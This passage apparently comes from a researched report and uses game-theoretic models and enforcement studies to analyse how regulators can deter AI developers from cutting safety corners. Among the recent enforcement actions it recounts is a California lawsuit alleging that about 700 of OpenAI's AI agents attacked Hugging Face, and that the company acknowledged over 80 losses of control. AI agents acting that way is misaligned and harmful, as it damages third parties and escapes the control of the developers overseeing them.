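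Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that, in a broad class of games, an ordinary regulator can't keep a reputation for strictness forever if firms observe it imperfectly, however patient it is. This doesn't contradict Levine and Fudenberg, whose guarantee concerns the total value from the start. A regulator with a discount factor of 0.9 gives about 65 percent of the weight to the first ten years, so it can do well on that measure and still lose its reputation later.

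Perfect observation can prevent the decline. Cripps and colleagues point out that a single lapse then exposes the regulator, and that fear of the consequences can keep it strict permanently. This is an argument for publishing every audit and waiver.

The result also applies only to conduct that the regulator would abandon if it were sure that firms would comply. It would stop auditing, for example, because auditing a compliant firm costs money and uncovers no violations. But it would have no reason to abandon a policy of refusing waivers, since the policy costs nothing when no firm asks for one. A reputation for refusing waivers may therefore last longer than one for thorough auditing, although firms in a fully compliant industry will rarely see it tested.

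### How turnover can keep a reputation alive

Reputations fade in this model because firms eventually become sure what kind of regulator they face, but they never do if the regulator might change. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson study a long-lived player that may be replaced at random without its opponents noticing. They find that a sufficiently patient player can benefit from reputation whatever has happened so far, provided replacements aren't too rare relative to its patience.

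Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that new leadership takes over, and 5 percent of new leaders are strict. However bad the regulator's record is, firms still see at least a 0.5 percent chance that a strict leader has just arrived. With 0.5 percent in the earlier formula, the longest that firms can doubt steady enforcement is ten years. This is a rough guide, because the leadership could change again during those years.

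Turnover thus makes officials less patient but gives them a reason to keep proving themselves. Moderate turnover may be better than none, especially if the agency's leaders change while its auditors stay.

*Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan 2001) explains why governments betray trust erratically and regain it slowly, using a model in which a government's trustworthiness can change. In Mailath and Samuelson's simplified version, suppose that the government has a 10 percent chance of being replaced each period and that half of new governments are trustworthy. A betrayal cuts trust, meaning the public's estimate of the chance that the government is trustworthy, to 5 percent. One period of good behaviour then raises it to 14 percent, a second to 30 percent and a third to 59 percent. If firms saw the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties as a betrayal, keeping to one deadline might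 not restore their trust.

### When firms see only a few audits

Random audits create another difficulty because firms may have to estimate the audit rate from past audits. In the earlier example, a firm complied if the chance of an audit was at least 25 percent, and the cheapest policy was to commit to almost exactly that rate, which works if firms know the rate.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, show that a random policy set exactly at the follower's tipping point generally fails under these conditions. Small sampling errors push the follower's estimate to the wrong side about half the time, and more observations don't fix this. The solution is to set the policy slightly away from the tipping point, and closer to it as the number of observations grows.

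Suppose a firm looks at 20 past opportunities for an audit and complies if at least five led to audits. Compliance costs are as before, an audit costs $20 million, and each unaudited violation causes $80 million of harm.

| True audit rate | Chance that the firm complies | Regulator's average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59% | $30 million |
| 40% | 95% | $10 million |

At the 25 percent rate, the regulator loses more than the $20 million it lost with no commitment. Extra audits that seem wasteful cut the loss by two-thirds. Publishing the rate, with a draw that firms can verify, would cost even less. Auditing every model avoids the problem, because a firm that sees even one case learns the whole policy.

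### What one fine did to other paper mills

The models assume that firms watch how a regulator treats others and adjust. Shimshack and Ward (2005) tested this in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, using data on water pollution from 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States. Each mill had to report its discharges every month. The data covered 23 regulatory authorities between 1988 and 1996 and included 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

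Shimshack and Ward estimated how likely a mill was to commit a violation in a given month after any mill in its state had been fined. They separately tested for an extra effect on the fined mill itself. They controlled for each mill's past enforcement and emissions, inspections, production capacity, local conditions, the season and the year.

One additional fine reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about 64 percent in the following year. Including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the reduction only to 67 percent, and that extra effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other mills reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine.

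A large response to a $48,000 fine is hard to explain by the money alone. The response makes more sense if mills had doubted that their regulator would punish anyone, and that doubt would have been reasonable when fines were so rare. The estimated effect fell to 27 percent in the second year, although the evidence for any second-year effect is weak. A fading effect would fit the models in which firms think the regulator may change and so give more weight to recent events.

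Only eight authorities issued the 24 fines in the study, so a few unusual cases could have skewed the results. Fines also tend to follow bad periods, so some of the improvement might have happened without them. The timing makes this less likely, because unexplained runs of violations faded within about three months, while fines came more than five months after the violation on average. The mills reported their own discharges, and a fine could have encouraged some to hide violations. Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this when they compared reports made with and without an inspector present, but a mill could have polluted less during the visit.

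The effect is probably weaker among AI developers than among paper mills, because a dispute over whether a developer followed its own safety framework is harder for others to learn from than a fine for excess discharge. A mill's discharge either exceeds its permit or doesn't, so other mills can easily tell what the fine was for. Developers are also much larger than mills, which may strengthen the effect. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution from 116 paper mills between 1979 and 1990, found that plants owned by larger firms responded less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions.

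### The record against AI developers

Regulators have begun to act against AI developers, but most of the record is investigations and unfinished lawsuits. The European Commission was still questioning companies in late November. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry, and several states have sued.

Florida's suit accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General. The Attorney General calls it the first state-led suit of its kind.

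California's suit over the Hugging Face attack comes closer to enforcing a safety standard, because it concerns how OpenAI developed and tested its models. The complaint describes about 700 AI agents attacking the platform over roughly two and a half days, Xinhua reported. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. OpenAI says it has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions, Boone reported.

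Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. The investigation uncovered information that rivals and the public didn't have. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it acknowledged to investigators. When most incidents stay private, the absence of a penalty is weak evidence that a regulator lacks resolve, because the regulator may not have known there was anything to punish.

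The conclusion other developers should draw from each event depends on how surprising the event is. The table gives illustrative figures for an authority that firms initially think is 20 percent likely to be strict.

| What firms see | Chance if the authority is strict | Chance if it is ordinary | Reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit after a widely reported attack | 100% | 70% | 26% |
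| A lawsuit over a skipped test that caused no harm | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| No fine in the first four months of new powers | 90% | 98% | 19% |
| No fine after three years of known violations | 10% | 80% | 3% |

On these figures, California's suit should raise firms' expectations of enforcement only a little. Many attorneys general would sue after an AI company's agents broke into another business, so the suit is weak evidence about what would happen to a developer that quietly skipped a test. A small case over a missed duty could strengthen a regulator's reputation for enforcement more than a large case after a disaster, and it would cost less to bring.

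Europe's lack of fines is even weaker evidence so far. The average fine in the paper mill study came more than five months after the violation, and those violations were far simpler to prove. But formal notices had no detectable effect on the mills, so developers may not take requests for information very seriously until one leads to a fine.

The lawsuit could also discourage other developers from disclosing incidents, since OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack itself and the state sued. The complaint partly counters this by accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. That makes silence risky too, but only for incidents that investigators eventually find.

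The outcome of the California case will matter more than the filing. If a court orders OpenAI to change how it tests models, other developers will see an authority impose a consequence that they can't treat as a minor expense. If the case ends years from now in a modest settlement, they will learn that the state is willing to sue but that they can afford it.

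## Firms that learn from recent profit and copy rivals

A developer may repeat what made money last year, or copy its most profitable rival, without comparing the present value of a fine with the cost of a test. Such a firm can gradually stop complying without deciding that a violation is worth the risk of a penalty, even if its managers care about losses ten years away.

### Copying whatever pays

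Replicator dynamics is the standard equation for a group whose members copy success. If x is the share of firms that comply, then in each period

change in x = x × (1 − x) × (profit from complying − profit from violating)

The product x(1 − x) is largest when half the firms comply. Copying is slow when one kind of firm is rare, because the others seldom come across it.

In the earlier audit example, safety work cost $25 million and the fine was $100 million. If the regulator audits half the firms each year, violators lose $50 million on average, so firms that comply come out $25 million ahead. In units of $100 million, that advantage is 0.25. If 60 percent of firms comply at the start, the share that complies rises by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.06, to 66 percent the next year.

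If every fine in this example arrives five years late, violators look $25 million better off until then, so compliance falls to 54 percent after one year and to about 30 percent after five. This happens without any firm discounting the future, because firms copy violators whose reported profits don't yet include the fines.

Q-learning, a method from AI research, describes a firm that learns from its own results. The firm keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation and adjusts it after every result:

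new estimate = old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for next period − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose a firm thinks skipping a test is worth $300 million over the long run. It skips the test, earns $40 million this year, and thinks its best option next year is worth $320 million. With α at 0.2 and δ at 0.9, this year's profit plus the discounted value of next year's option is 40 + 288 = $328 million, so the estimate rises by a fifth of the $28 million difference, to $305.6 million. If a fine had turned the $40 million profit into a $60 million loss, the estimate would have dropped to $285.6 million.

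### Private regulators that stop investing

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents an early model in which AI companies and their regulators both learn by copying. It concerns a proposal for "regulatory markets", where the government sets safety targets and every AI company must hire a licensed private regulator to check that it meets them.

The companies' side of the model comes from a race described in full in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). Two companies compete for a large prize. Safe work costs more and is slower, but if an unsafe company wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains. The table shows one company's average payoff per round when the prize is worth 100 per round, safety costs 1, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The table omits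 small earnings during the race.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Company works safely | 49 | −1 |
| Company works unsafely | 60 | 30 |

A company earns more from unsafe work whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both worked safely. Bova and colleagues call the range of disaster risks where this conflict arises the "dilemma zone". If unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work, the zone runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s), which is 33 to 78 percent in this example. Above the zone, copying rivals leads companies to work safely without a regulator. Below it, the companies earn more in total when both take the risk.

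That lower limit is questionable because the "society" whose interests define it consists only of the companies. If unsafe work were four times as fast, a 70 percent chance of disaster would count as worth taking in the model. Bova and colleagues also try a version that includes harm to outsiders, and find that the case for regulation is much stronger once this harm reaches about a fifth of the benefit of getting AI early.

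Fifty companies learn by comparing payoffs and sometimes copying one another. The chance that one company copies another is 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is the other company's payoff minus its own and β is the strength of copying. At the value Bova and colleagues use, 0.02, a company earning 49 copies one earning 60 about 55 percent of the time. This slight bias toward the higher earner shifts the whole industry over many comparisons. Companies also occasionally try a strategy at random.

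Fifty regulators learn in the same way. A regulator can spend 1 on good testing tools and staff and catch unsafe work 60 percent of the time, or spend nothing and catch nobody. It slows any company it catches to half the safe speed. When the regulator has invested, this penalty makes safe work more profitable than unsafe work against either kind of rival. Companies see whether their regulator has invested before they choose, so some learn to be safe only when it has.

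The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty pays 1.2 for catching unsafe work. A "vigilant" incentive pays 1.2 to every regulator but takes the money back from one that misses unsafe work. These are a regulator's net payoffs:

| What companies do | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, doesn't invest | Vigilant, regulator invests | Vigilant, doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
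| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Under the bounty, a regulator never profits from investing in better tools. A bounty of 2 would cover the cost of 1 while companies were unsafe, since 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. But once companies noticed the better tools, they would behave safely. The regulator would then have nobody to catch and would lose 1 a round until it copied regulators that spend nothing, after which companies would go back to unsafe work. The inspection game has the same problem, with an agency in place of private firms.

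The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterrence whether or not there are violators to catch. When companies adjust to their regulator, a regulator that invests earns 0.2, while one that doesn't earns nothing because the government takes the money back. In the simulations, many, but not all, regulators in the dilemma zone invested.

The bottom row of the table shows one reason for the lapses. While regulators invest, companies that are always safe look the same as companies that are safe only because their regulator invests, so the industry can drift from one habit to the other without anyone noticing. Once companies are always safe, a regulator that doesn't invest earns 1.2 and one that does earns 0.2, so regulators copy the one that doesn't, and unsafe work can return. The top row shows another obstacle. When companies are always unsafe, a regulator that invests has only a 36 percent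 chance of catching both companies and keeping its payment, so the payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to make investing worthwhile. Bova and colleagues warn that payments this large would also keep regulators investing where the risk is too low to justify slowing companies down.

The scheme also depends on the government finding unsafe work that the private regulator missed, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. This makes it less appealing, because a government that could do so reliably would have less need of private regulators. The scheme assumes that regulators are tempted only to save money. In *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (2026), regulators also copy more profitable behavior, and some honest ones learn to take bribes from tax evaders.

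The assumption that firms learn from recent profit and copy rivals may not suit the companies that build the most capable models. There are a handful of them, not fifty, and Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may look further ahead and imitate less. They defend the method as a first approximation. It probably fits the leading laboratories less well than the many smaller firms that adapt other companies' models.

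### Clear rules and firms that settle near the limit

Clear limits helped paper mills learn from each other's fines, but such limits may also let firms learn how little they need to do to comply. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated this with 80 firms that use Q-learning and copy profitable competitors. Each firm chooses among seven levels of care, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it.

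The simulation compares five regimes. Two have fixed rules, one vague and the other precise enough for a computer to check. The remaining three use precise rules that the regulator revises. In the first, the regulator tightens the limit and adds audits when harm rises. In the second, the regulator itself uses Q-learning to revise the rules. The third, an "anti-gaming" design, makes audits less predictable and orders a review when outcomes look harmful, even if the firm is formally within the limit. It does this within its ordinary audit budget.

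Every regime ran 30 times, and each run lasted 240 periods. All regimes faced the same 30 sets of random events, one set per run. The table gives averages over the last 30 percent of each run.

| Regime | Consumer harm | Firms just inside the limit | Firms over the limit | Rule-change index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 0.175 | 37% | 22% | 0 |
| Precise, fixed | 0.202 | 41% | 27% | 0 |
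| Precise, revised when harm rises | 0.194 | 41% | 22% | 0.24 |
| Precise, revised by a learning regulator | 0.183 | 38% | 19% | 3.11 |
| Precise, anti-gaming | 0.177 | 38% | 21% | 0.20 |

Making the rule precise raised harm by about 15 percent. Ordinary revisions reversed less than a third of that increase, and firms mostly shifted their behavior to match the new limit. The learning regulator reduced harm more, but it changed its rules about 13 times as much as the ordinary one. That would be a serious drawback for safeguards that take a year to build, though He thinks this regulator may have had too little training. The anti-gaming design cut harm almost to the level seen under the vague rule.

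Most of the anti-gaming design's benefit came from checking outcomes. Removing that check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the unpredictable audits raised it only to 0.179. Harm was 0.196 under a regulator that had a third more audits but neither outcome checks nor unpredictable audits. This is discouraging for AI disasters, because outcome checks work only if the regulator can observe harm early, and a rare catastrophe causes no observable harm until it is too late.

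He warns that the parameters are design choices rather than estimates from any real industry, and that the statistical tests measure only variation between simulated runs. He assumed that cheaper conduct does more harm and that firms copy each other more readily when rules are clear. When he made only the regulator's measurements more precise and kept everything else as it was under the vague rule, harm was only 0.179. So most of the damage in the headline result comes from assumptions about how firms respond to precise rules, and someone would have to test those on real firms. The simulation is a reason to check for clustering near a limit after a standard takes effect, but it only weakly supports writing vague standards.

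### Why lost compliance comes back slowly

If firms copy each other, an industry's past compliance affects how quickly it responds to a new penalty. Suppose compliance becomes more profitable than non-compliance by a constant 0.1 a year on the scale used above. Under replicator dynamics in continuous time, an industry where 10 percent of firms comply takes 22 years to reach 50 percent. If only 1 percent comply, it takes 46 years, because there are fewer compliant firms to copy.

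Polyak and Zdyrski (2026), in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, found a mild version of this in a model of the US pharmaceutical industry. Their replicator equations track the shares of firms that comply, regulators who inspect and members of the public who scrutinise firms. They fitted the model to indices of recalls, warning letters, inspections and similar data from 2010 to 2024, then varied the subsidy paid to compliant firms. A subsidy of 0.325 was enough for compliance to end above 90 percent when 95 percent of firms complied at the start. When only 5 percent did, it took 0.35, about 8 percent more.

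The difference is small, and it doesn't mean that the industry can get stuck, because in this part of the model a market that has nearly abandoned compliance does recover, but too slowly to finish in the roughly 150 years allowed. Compliance also never settles, and instead rises and falls in cycles of about a century. When more than 90 percent of firms comply, inspecting is no longer worthwhile, so regulators withdraw, violations spread and the regulators return. If regulators react to conditions 18 months out of date, the low point of compliance falls from 65 to 55 percent.

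Polyak and Zdyrski suggest that the pattern may carry over to AI. They write that if safety testing becomes too burdensome, technology firms may stop complying and treat fines as an operating cost. They propose using rewards rather than penalties, modelled on the priority review vouchers that US drug regulators give for neglected-disease treatments. A voucher entitles its holder to a faster review of a later drug, and companies have sold them to one another for $67.5 million to $350 million. A faster pre-release assessment could also be worth a lot to an AI developer. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, launching two weeks sooner brings forward about $770 million in sales.

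The suggestion isn't based on any data about AI. Even for drugs, Polyak and Zdyrski fitted eight constants to eight observations, and four of the constants ended up at the edge of the range they allowed. They also assumed that the burden of regulation grows with the cube of red tape, and this choice largely determines how suddenly compliance collapses in their model.

Where an industry starts may matter less than whether its incentives are strong enough. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) applies replicator equations to AI companies, users and regulators from 64 starting points. When rewards and penalties were weak, all 64 led to non-cooperation.

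### Language models as developer, regulator and user

Researchers have also replaced the equations with language models. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large the roles of an AI developer, a regulator and a user, and described the payoffs in a prompt. A developer earns 4 points if the user adopts its product. Developing safely reduces its payoff by 0.5 points, and a strict regulator takes 1.5 points from an unsafe developer. A developer trying only to maximize its points would comply if it thought the chance of a strict regulator was at least one in three.

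In single games, GPT-4o and Mistral Large reacted in opposite ways when users could see the regulator's reputation and choose to trust the product only if that reputation was good. With GPT-4o, users trusted more, and developers and regulators behaved better. With Mistral Large, users refused to trust, developers cut corners and regulators were lenient.

Games of ten rounds let the players react to one another. When GPT-4o played the developers and regulators, they began by cooperating but cooperated less as the rounds went on. With Mistral Large, cooperation dipped and then recovered. Testing only one of the models could have led to a confident but misleading conclusion about whether repeated dealings help.

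Language models also learn differently from people. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose repeatedly between two options. On average, the models picked the option with the higher payoff in the previous round 78 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for people. Both studies used models from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

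These games are an easy way to test whether a result depends on a detail of the set-up, and they would be direct evidence about a company that let such models make its compliance decisions. They are poor evidence about other firms. A language model playing a developer has no payroll, shareholders or lawyers, losing points has no real consequences for it, and its choices may reflect what people have written about AI companies. Newer simulations address some of the technical problems. The one in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares three families of language model and hides the regulator's interventions from the simulated AI providers, which can detect them only by their effects. Agreement between models would still not show that companies behave the same way.

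### Learning from profit is not the same as discounting

A firm that learns from recent profit can look like one that discounts heavily, since both neglect a disaster that may come years later. Removing the delay can separate the two explanations. In one of Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks, a risky option paid 1 point 90 percent of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. The safe option always paid zero. Results came immediately, so there was nothing to discount, and participants saw what both options would have paid. People still chose the risky option 71 percent of the time over 100 rounds, and the language models did so 74 to 90 percent of the time.

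Part of the reason is that small samples often contain fewer rare events than the odds would predict. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues point out that if 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a source with a 10 percent chance of some event, about 392 of them will see it once or never. Their experiment offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Among people who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who had to discover the odds by sampling.

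The same thing could happen to a developer that cares fully about the future. Suppose skipping a safety measure saves $40 million a year but carries a 2 percent yearly chance of a $5 billion loss. The developer initially knows that this means an average net loss of $60 million a year, so it complies. But each year it moves its estimate of the yearly profit from skipping the measure a fifth of the way towards the result of a rival that doesn't comply. The rival has about a 90 percent chance of going five years without the loss. If it does, the developer's estimate rises from −$60 million to −$40 million, −$24 million, −$11 million, −$1 million and finally +$7 million. The developer then thinks that skipping the measure is profitable, for reasons unrelated to its discount rate.

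Delay makes the error worse. If the loss comes five years after the decision that caused it, even an unlucky rival looks successful until then. When the loss arrives, a simple learner may also blame whatever the rival is doing at that point instead of the earlier decision. And if the loss bankrupts the rival, other firms can copy only the firms that were lucky enough to survive.

Whether a firm learns from experience or knowingly discounts future harms affects which penalties work. Becker's cheap policy of rare but enormous fines assumes that firms know the odds of being fined. A firm that learns from experience would almost never see such a fine, so it would take even less care. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* reports that mild, likely punishments tend to work better than harsh, unlikely ones, which fits this account. Publicizing the true odds could also help a firm that learns from experience,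 but not one that already knows them and discounts heavily.

Psychologists disagree about why experience misleads people. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, found that moderately taxing the more attractive of two risky options made people safer, but that a heavy tax made them less safe. When the tax is too high, people may move to the other risky option instead of the safe one. One explanation is that people rely on a few remembered outcomes, which rarely include a disaster. Spektor and Wulff, in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, instead blame the extra weight people give to recent outcomes, so by "myopia" they mean a focus on the recent past rather than neglect of the future.

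All of this evidence comes from individuals choosing between small gambles. A large AI developer can pay people to estimate the odds of a disaster and study accidents elsewhere, so it can learn about the risk without having an accident of its own. But *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes how even physicians with long experience may underweight rare harms, because a few recent cases influence them more than all their earlier ones. A safety team's estimate of a 2 percent risk may likewise influence a company less with each model it releases without an accident.

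## Competition between AI developers and the weight they give to later disaster

A serious AI disaster could ruin the company that caused it, and its rivals too. A developer that judges this risk correctly has a reason to be careful even if nobody would fine it. How careful it is also depends on what it expects its competitors to do. Economists who have modelled this competition disagree about how much the firms' patience matters.

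### Two firms and a safety threshold

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm in their model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard either stays constant or grows with the distance above the threshold.

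A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms lose nothing else, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to other people. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit is

profit = e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)

The gain from a firm's own progress is a, and the loss from its rival's progress is b. Because a is larger than b, both firms earn more when they advance together.

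If both firms race, they go at full speed forever. Under restraint, a firm that is behind catches up. Once both reach the threshold, they advance with it at speed g and run no risk. To compare racing with restraint, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give endless racing the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may change over time.

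| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or restraint |
| Above (1 − g)a | Restraint only |

In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour. These results assume that firms respond only to current capabilities and the current threshold.

The cutoffs follow from how much profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. If both firms slow from full speed to the threshold's speed, each firm's profit growth falls by (1 − g)(a − b). If the hazard is smaller than that, both would rather race. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)a, because it gives up its own progress and its rival's progress still hurts it. Between the cutoffs, a firm would slow down if its rival did the same, but not otherwise.

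If a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so an effective hazard of 0.9 allows both racing and restraint. In this example, each firm now earns profit at a rate of $1 billion per unit of time, and the discount rate is 3 per unit. One unit is the time in which two racing firms multiply their profits by about 2.7. If the firms are level at the threshold, each firm's future profits are worth $400 million today under restraint and $345 million in a race.

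Both firms do better if both slow down, but neither can bring this about alone. Suppose one firm is at the threshold and the other is slightly behind. If the leader slows down while its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's profits are worth $340 million, compared with $345 million if the leader had raced throughout. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the leader's profits are worth $370 million.

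The firms' own losses protect the public less than this example may suggest. The lower cutoff equals the extra profit growth from racing, so if racing made both firms' profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster, a steady 10 percent yearly risk of losing everything wouldn't be enough to make them stop.

Restraint also has to start early. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it would give up a lot of growth by waiting for safety research to catch up, and would remain exposed to disaster in the meantime, so it keeps racing. Faster safety research reduces the growth a firm gives up through restraint. With g at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms.

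### When the discount rate matters

In the example, the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold. A race that starts at the threshold is therefore almost safe at first and becomes dangerous later. The table shows what Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives at other discount rates, with everything else the same.

| Discount rate per unit of time | Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
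| 1.5 | 1.26 | Restraint only |
| 2 | 1.12 | Restraint only |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing or restraint |
| 5 | 0.62 | Racing or restraint |
| 10 | 0.33 | Racing only |

An impatient firm cares mostly about the early, safer part of the race, so it gives less weight to the same danger than a patient firm does. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms with a discount rate of 10 will race whatever strategies they use, so even threats can't stop them.

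If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard equals the hazard, and neither cutoff depends on the discount rate. This is because racing for a moment longer raises all of a firm's later profits by some percentage and puts those same profits at risk, so discounting shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

Whether patience matters therefore depends on how the danger grows, which nobody has measured for AI. The rates in the table are also hard to convert to yearly rates. For a race with no end, Fudenberg and Koh have to assume that firms discount future profits faster than those profits grow, since the profits would otherwise have infinite value. A developer whose profits double every year would violate this assumption at any ordinary discount rate.

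### Hidden internal models

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag during which a new model is hidden from rivals, earns no profit and creates no risk.

A firm can then race in secret while its rival holds back. After a lag, the rival finds out and starts racing too, but it can't close the first firm's lead. With the numbers from the example and a constant hazard of 0.9, secret racing is worth $395 million if the lag is half a unit of time and $410 million if it is one unit. Restraint is worth $400 million, so firms will keep holding back only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61 units.

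Impatience makes this problem worse even though the hazard is constant, because a firm that cheats profits from its lead before its rival can respond. At a discount rate of 1.5, restraint survives if the rival's response lags by up to 1.41 units, but at a rate of 10 the limit is 0.17. Below the lower cutoff, restraint fails at any lag, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag.

Firms that want restraint could therefore gain by letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an evaluator such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, inside the companies. An evaluator shortens the lag only if it can tell the rival or a regulator what it finds.

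### Racing however patient the players are

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players, which could be companies or countries, compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy it ends the game. Their payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

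Follower = S × p × V − (1 − p) × D

V is the value of the prize, S the share that goes to the follower, p the probability that the system is safe, D each player's loss in a disaster, and I the leader's investment.

Suppose the leader takes all of a $50 billion prize. The system is 80 percent likely to be safe, a disaster would cost each player $200 billion, and the investment is $10 billion. The leader then expects to lose $10 billion and the follower $40 billion, so each player would rather lead even though both expect to lose money.

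The possible disaster reduces both payoffs by the same $40 billion, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. If the disaster would cost $2 trillion instead, the leader would expect to lose $370 billion and the follower $400 billion, so leading would still be better by $30 billion. Discounting doesn't change this either, because an impatient player would give less weight to a disaster ten years after deployment in both payoffs.

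A player that believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's system is only 70 percent likely to be safe, following would cost it $60 billion, while leading would cost it $50 billion. It would then deploy first even if the prize were worthless.

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens when one player waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys immediately with a system that is just as dangerous, so waiting can't reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, and a leader can remove it by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up.

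Tan's payoffs leave out the possibility that neither player deploys. If that outcome were worth zero to both, a player that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too, because it would lose $10 billion by deploying alone. The example would then resemble the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the outcome depends on what each player expects its rival to do. Tan defends the omission by arguing that the race is already under way. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation can be stable, but in a model where players decide before the race begins.

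Second place is also worth much more in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both firms keep earning until a disaster, than in Tan's, where the winner dominates permanently. If the follower in the example instead received about 44 percent of the prize, the players would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together.

This difference affects the value of transparency. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both players are far from deploying. Near the end, however, a player that sees its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system first. That danger is smaller if the second firm can still run a profitable business. Developers today release one model after another, and several sell competing products, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions better. Tan's assumptions would fit better if a single system could give its owner a lasting advantage.

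### Whether danger itself makes people impatient

In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner argue that people who face a greater risk of extinction discount the future more heavily and so invest less in reducing that risk. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite result, that a greater hazard makes restraint more likely.

If a firm earns $1 billion a year, discounts at 3 percent and would lose everything in a disaster, a 2 percent yearly chance of disaster makes its future profits worth $20 billion ($1 billion divided by 0.05). A precaution that cuts the chance to 1 percent raises their value to $25 billion. But if the chance starts at 10 percent, cutting it to 9 percent raises their value only from $7.7 billion to $8.3 billion. The firm would therefore pay up to $5 billion for the first precaution and about $0.6 billion for the second, although both remove one percentage point of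 risk.

The result reverses if the firm can remove the whole risk. Going from 10 percent to zero is worth $25.6 billion, compared with $13.3 billion for going from 2 percent to zero. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can remove the whole risk, because they face no danger as long as both stay at the threshold. A developer that can reduce only its own small part of a large risk is closer to the earlier case, and has less reason to act as the total risk grows.

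### When patience speeds up release

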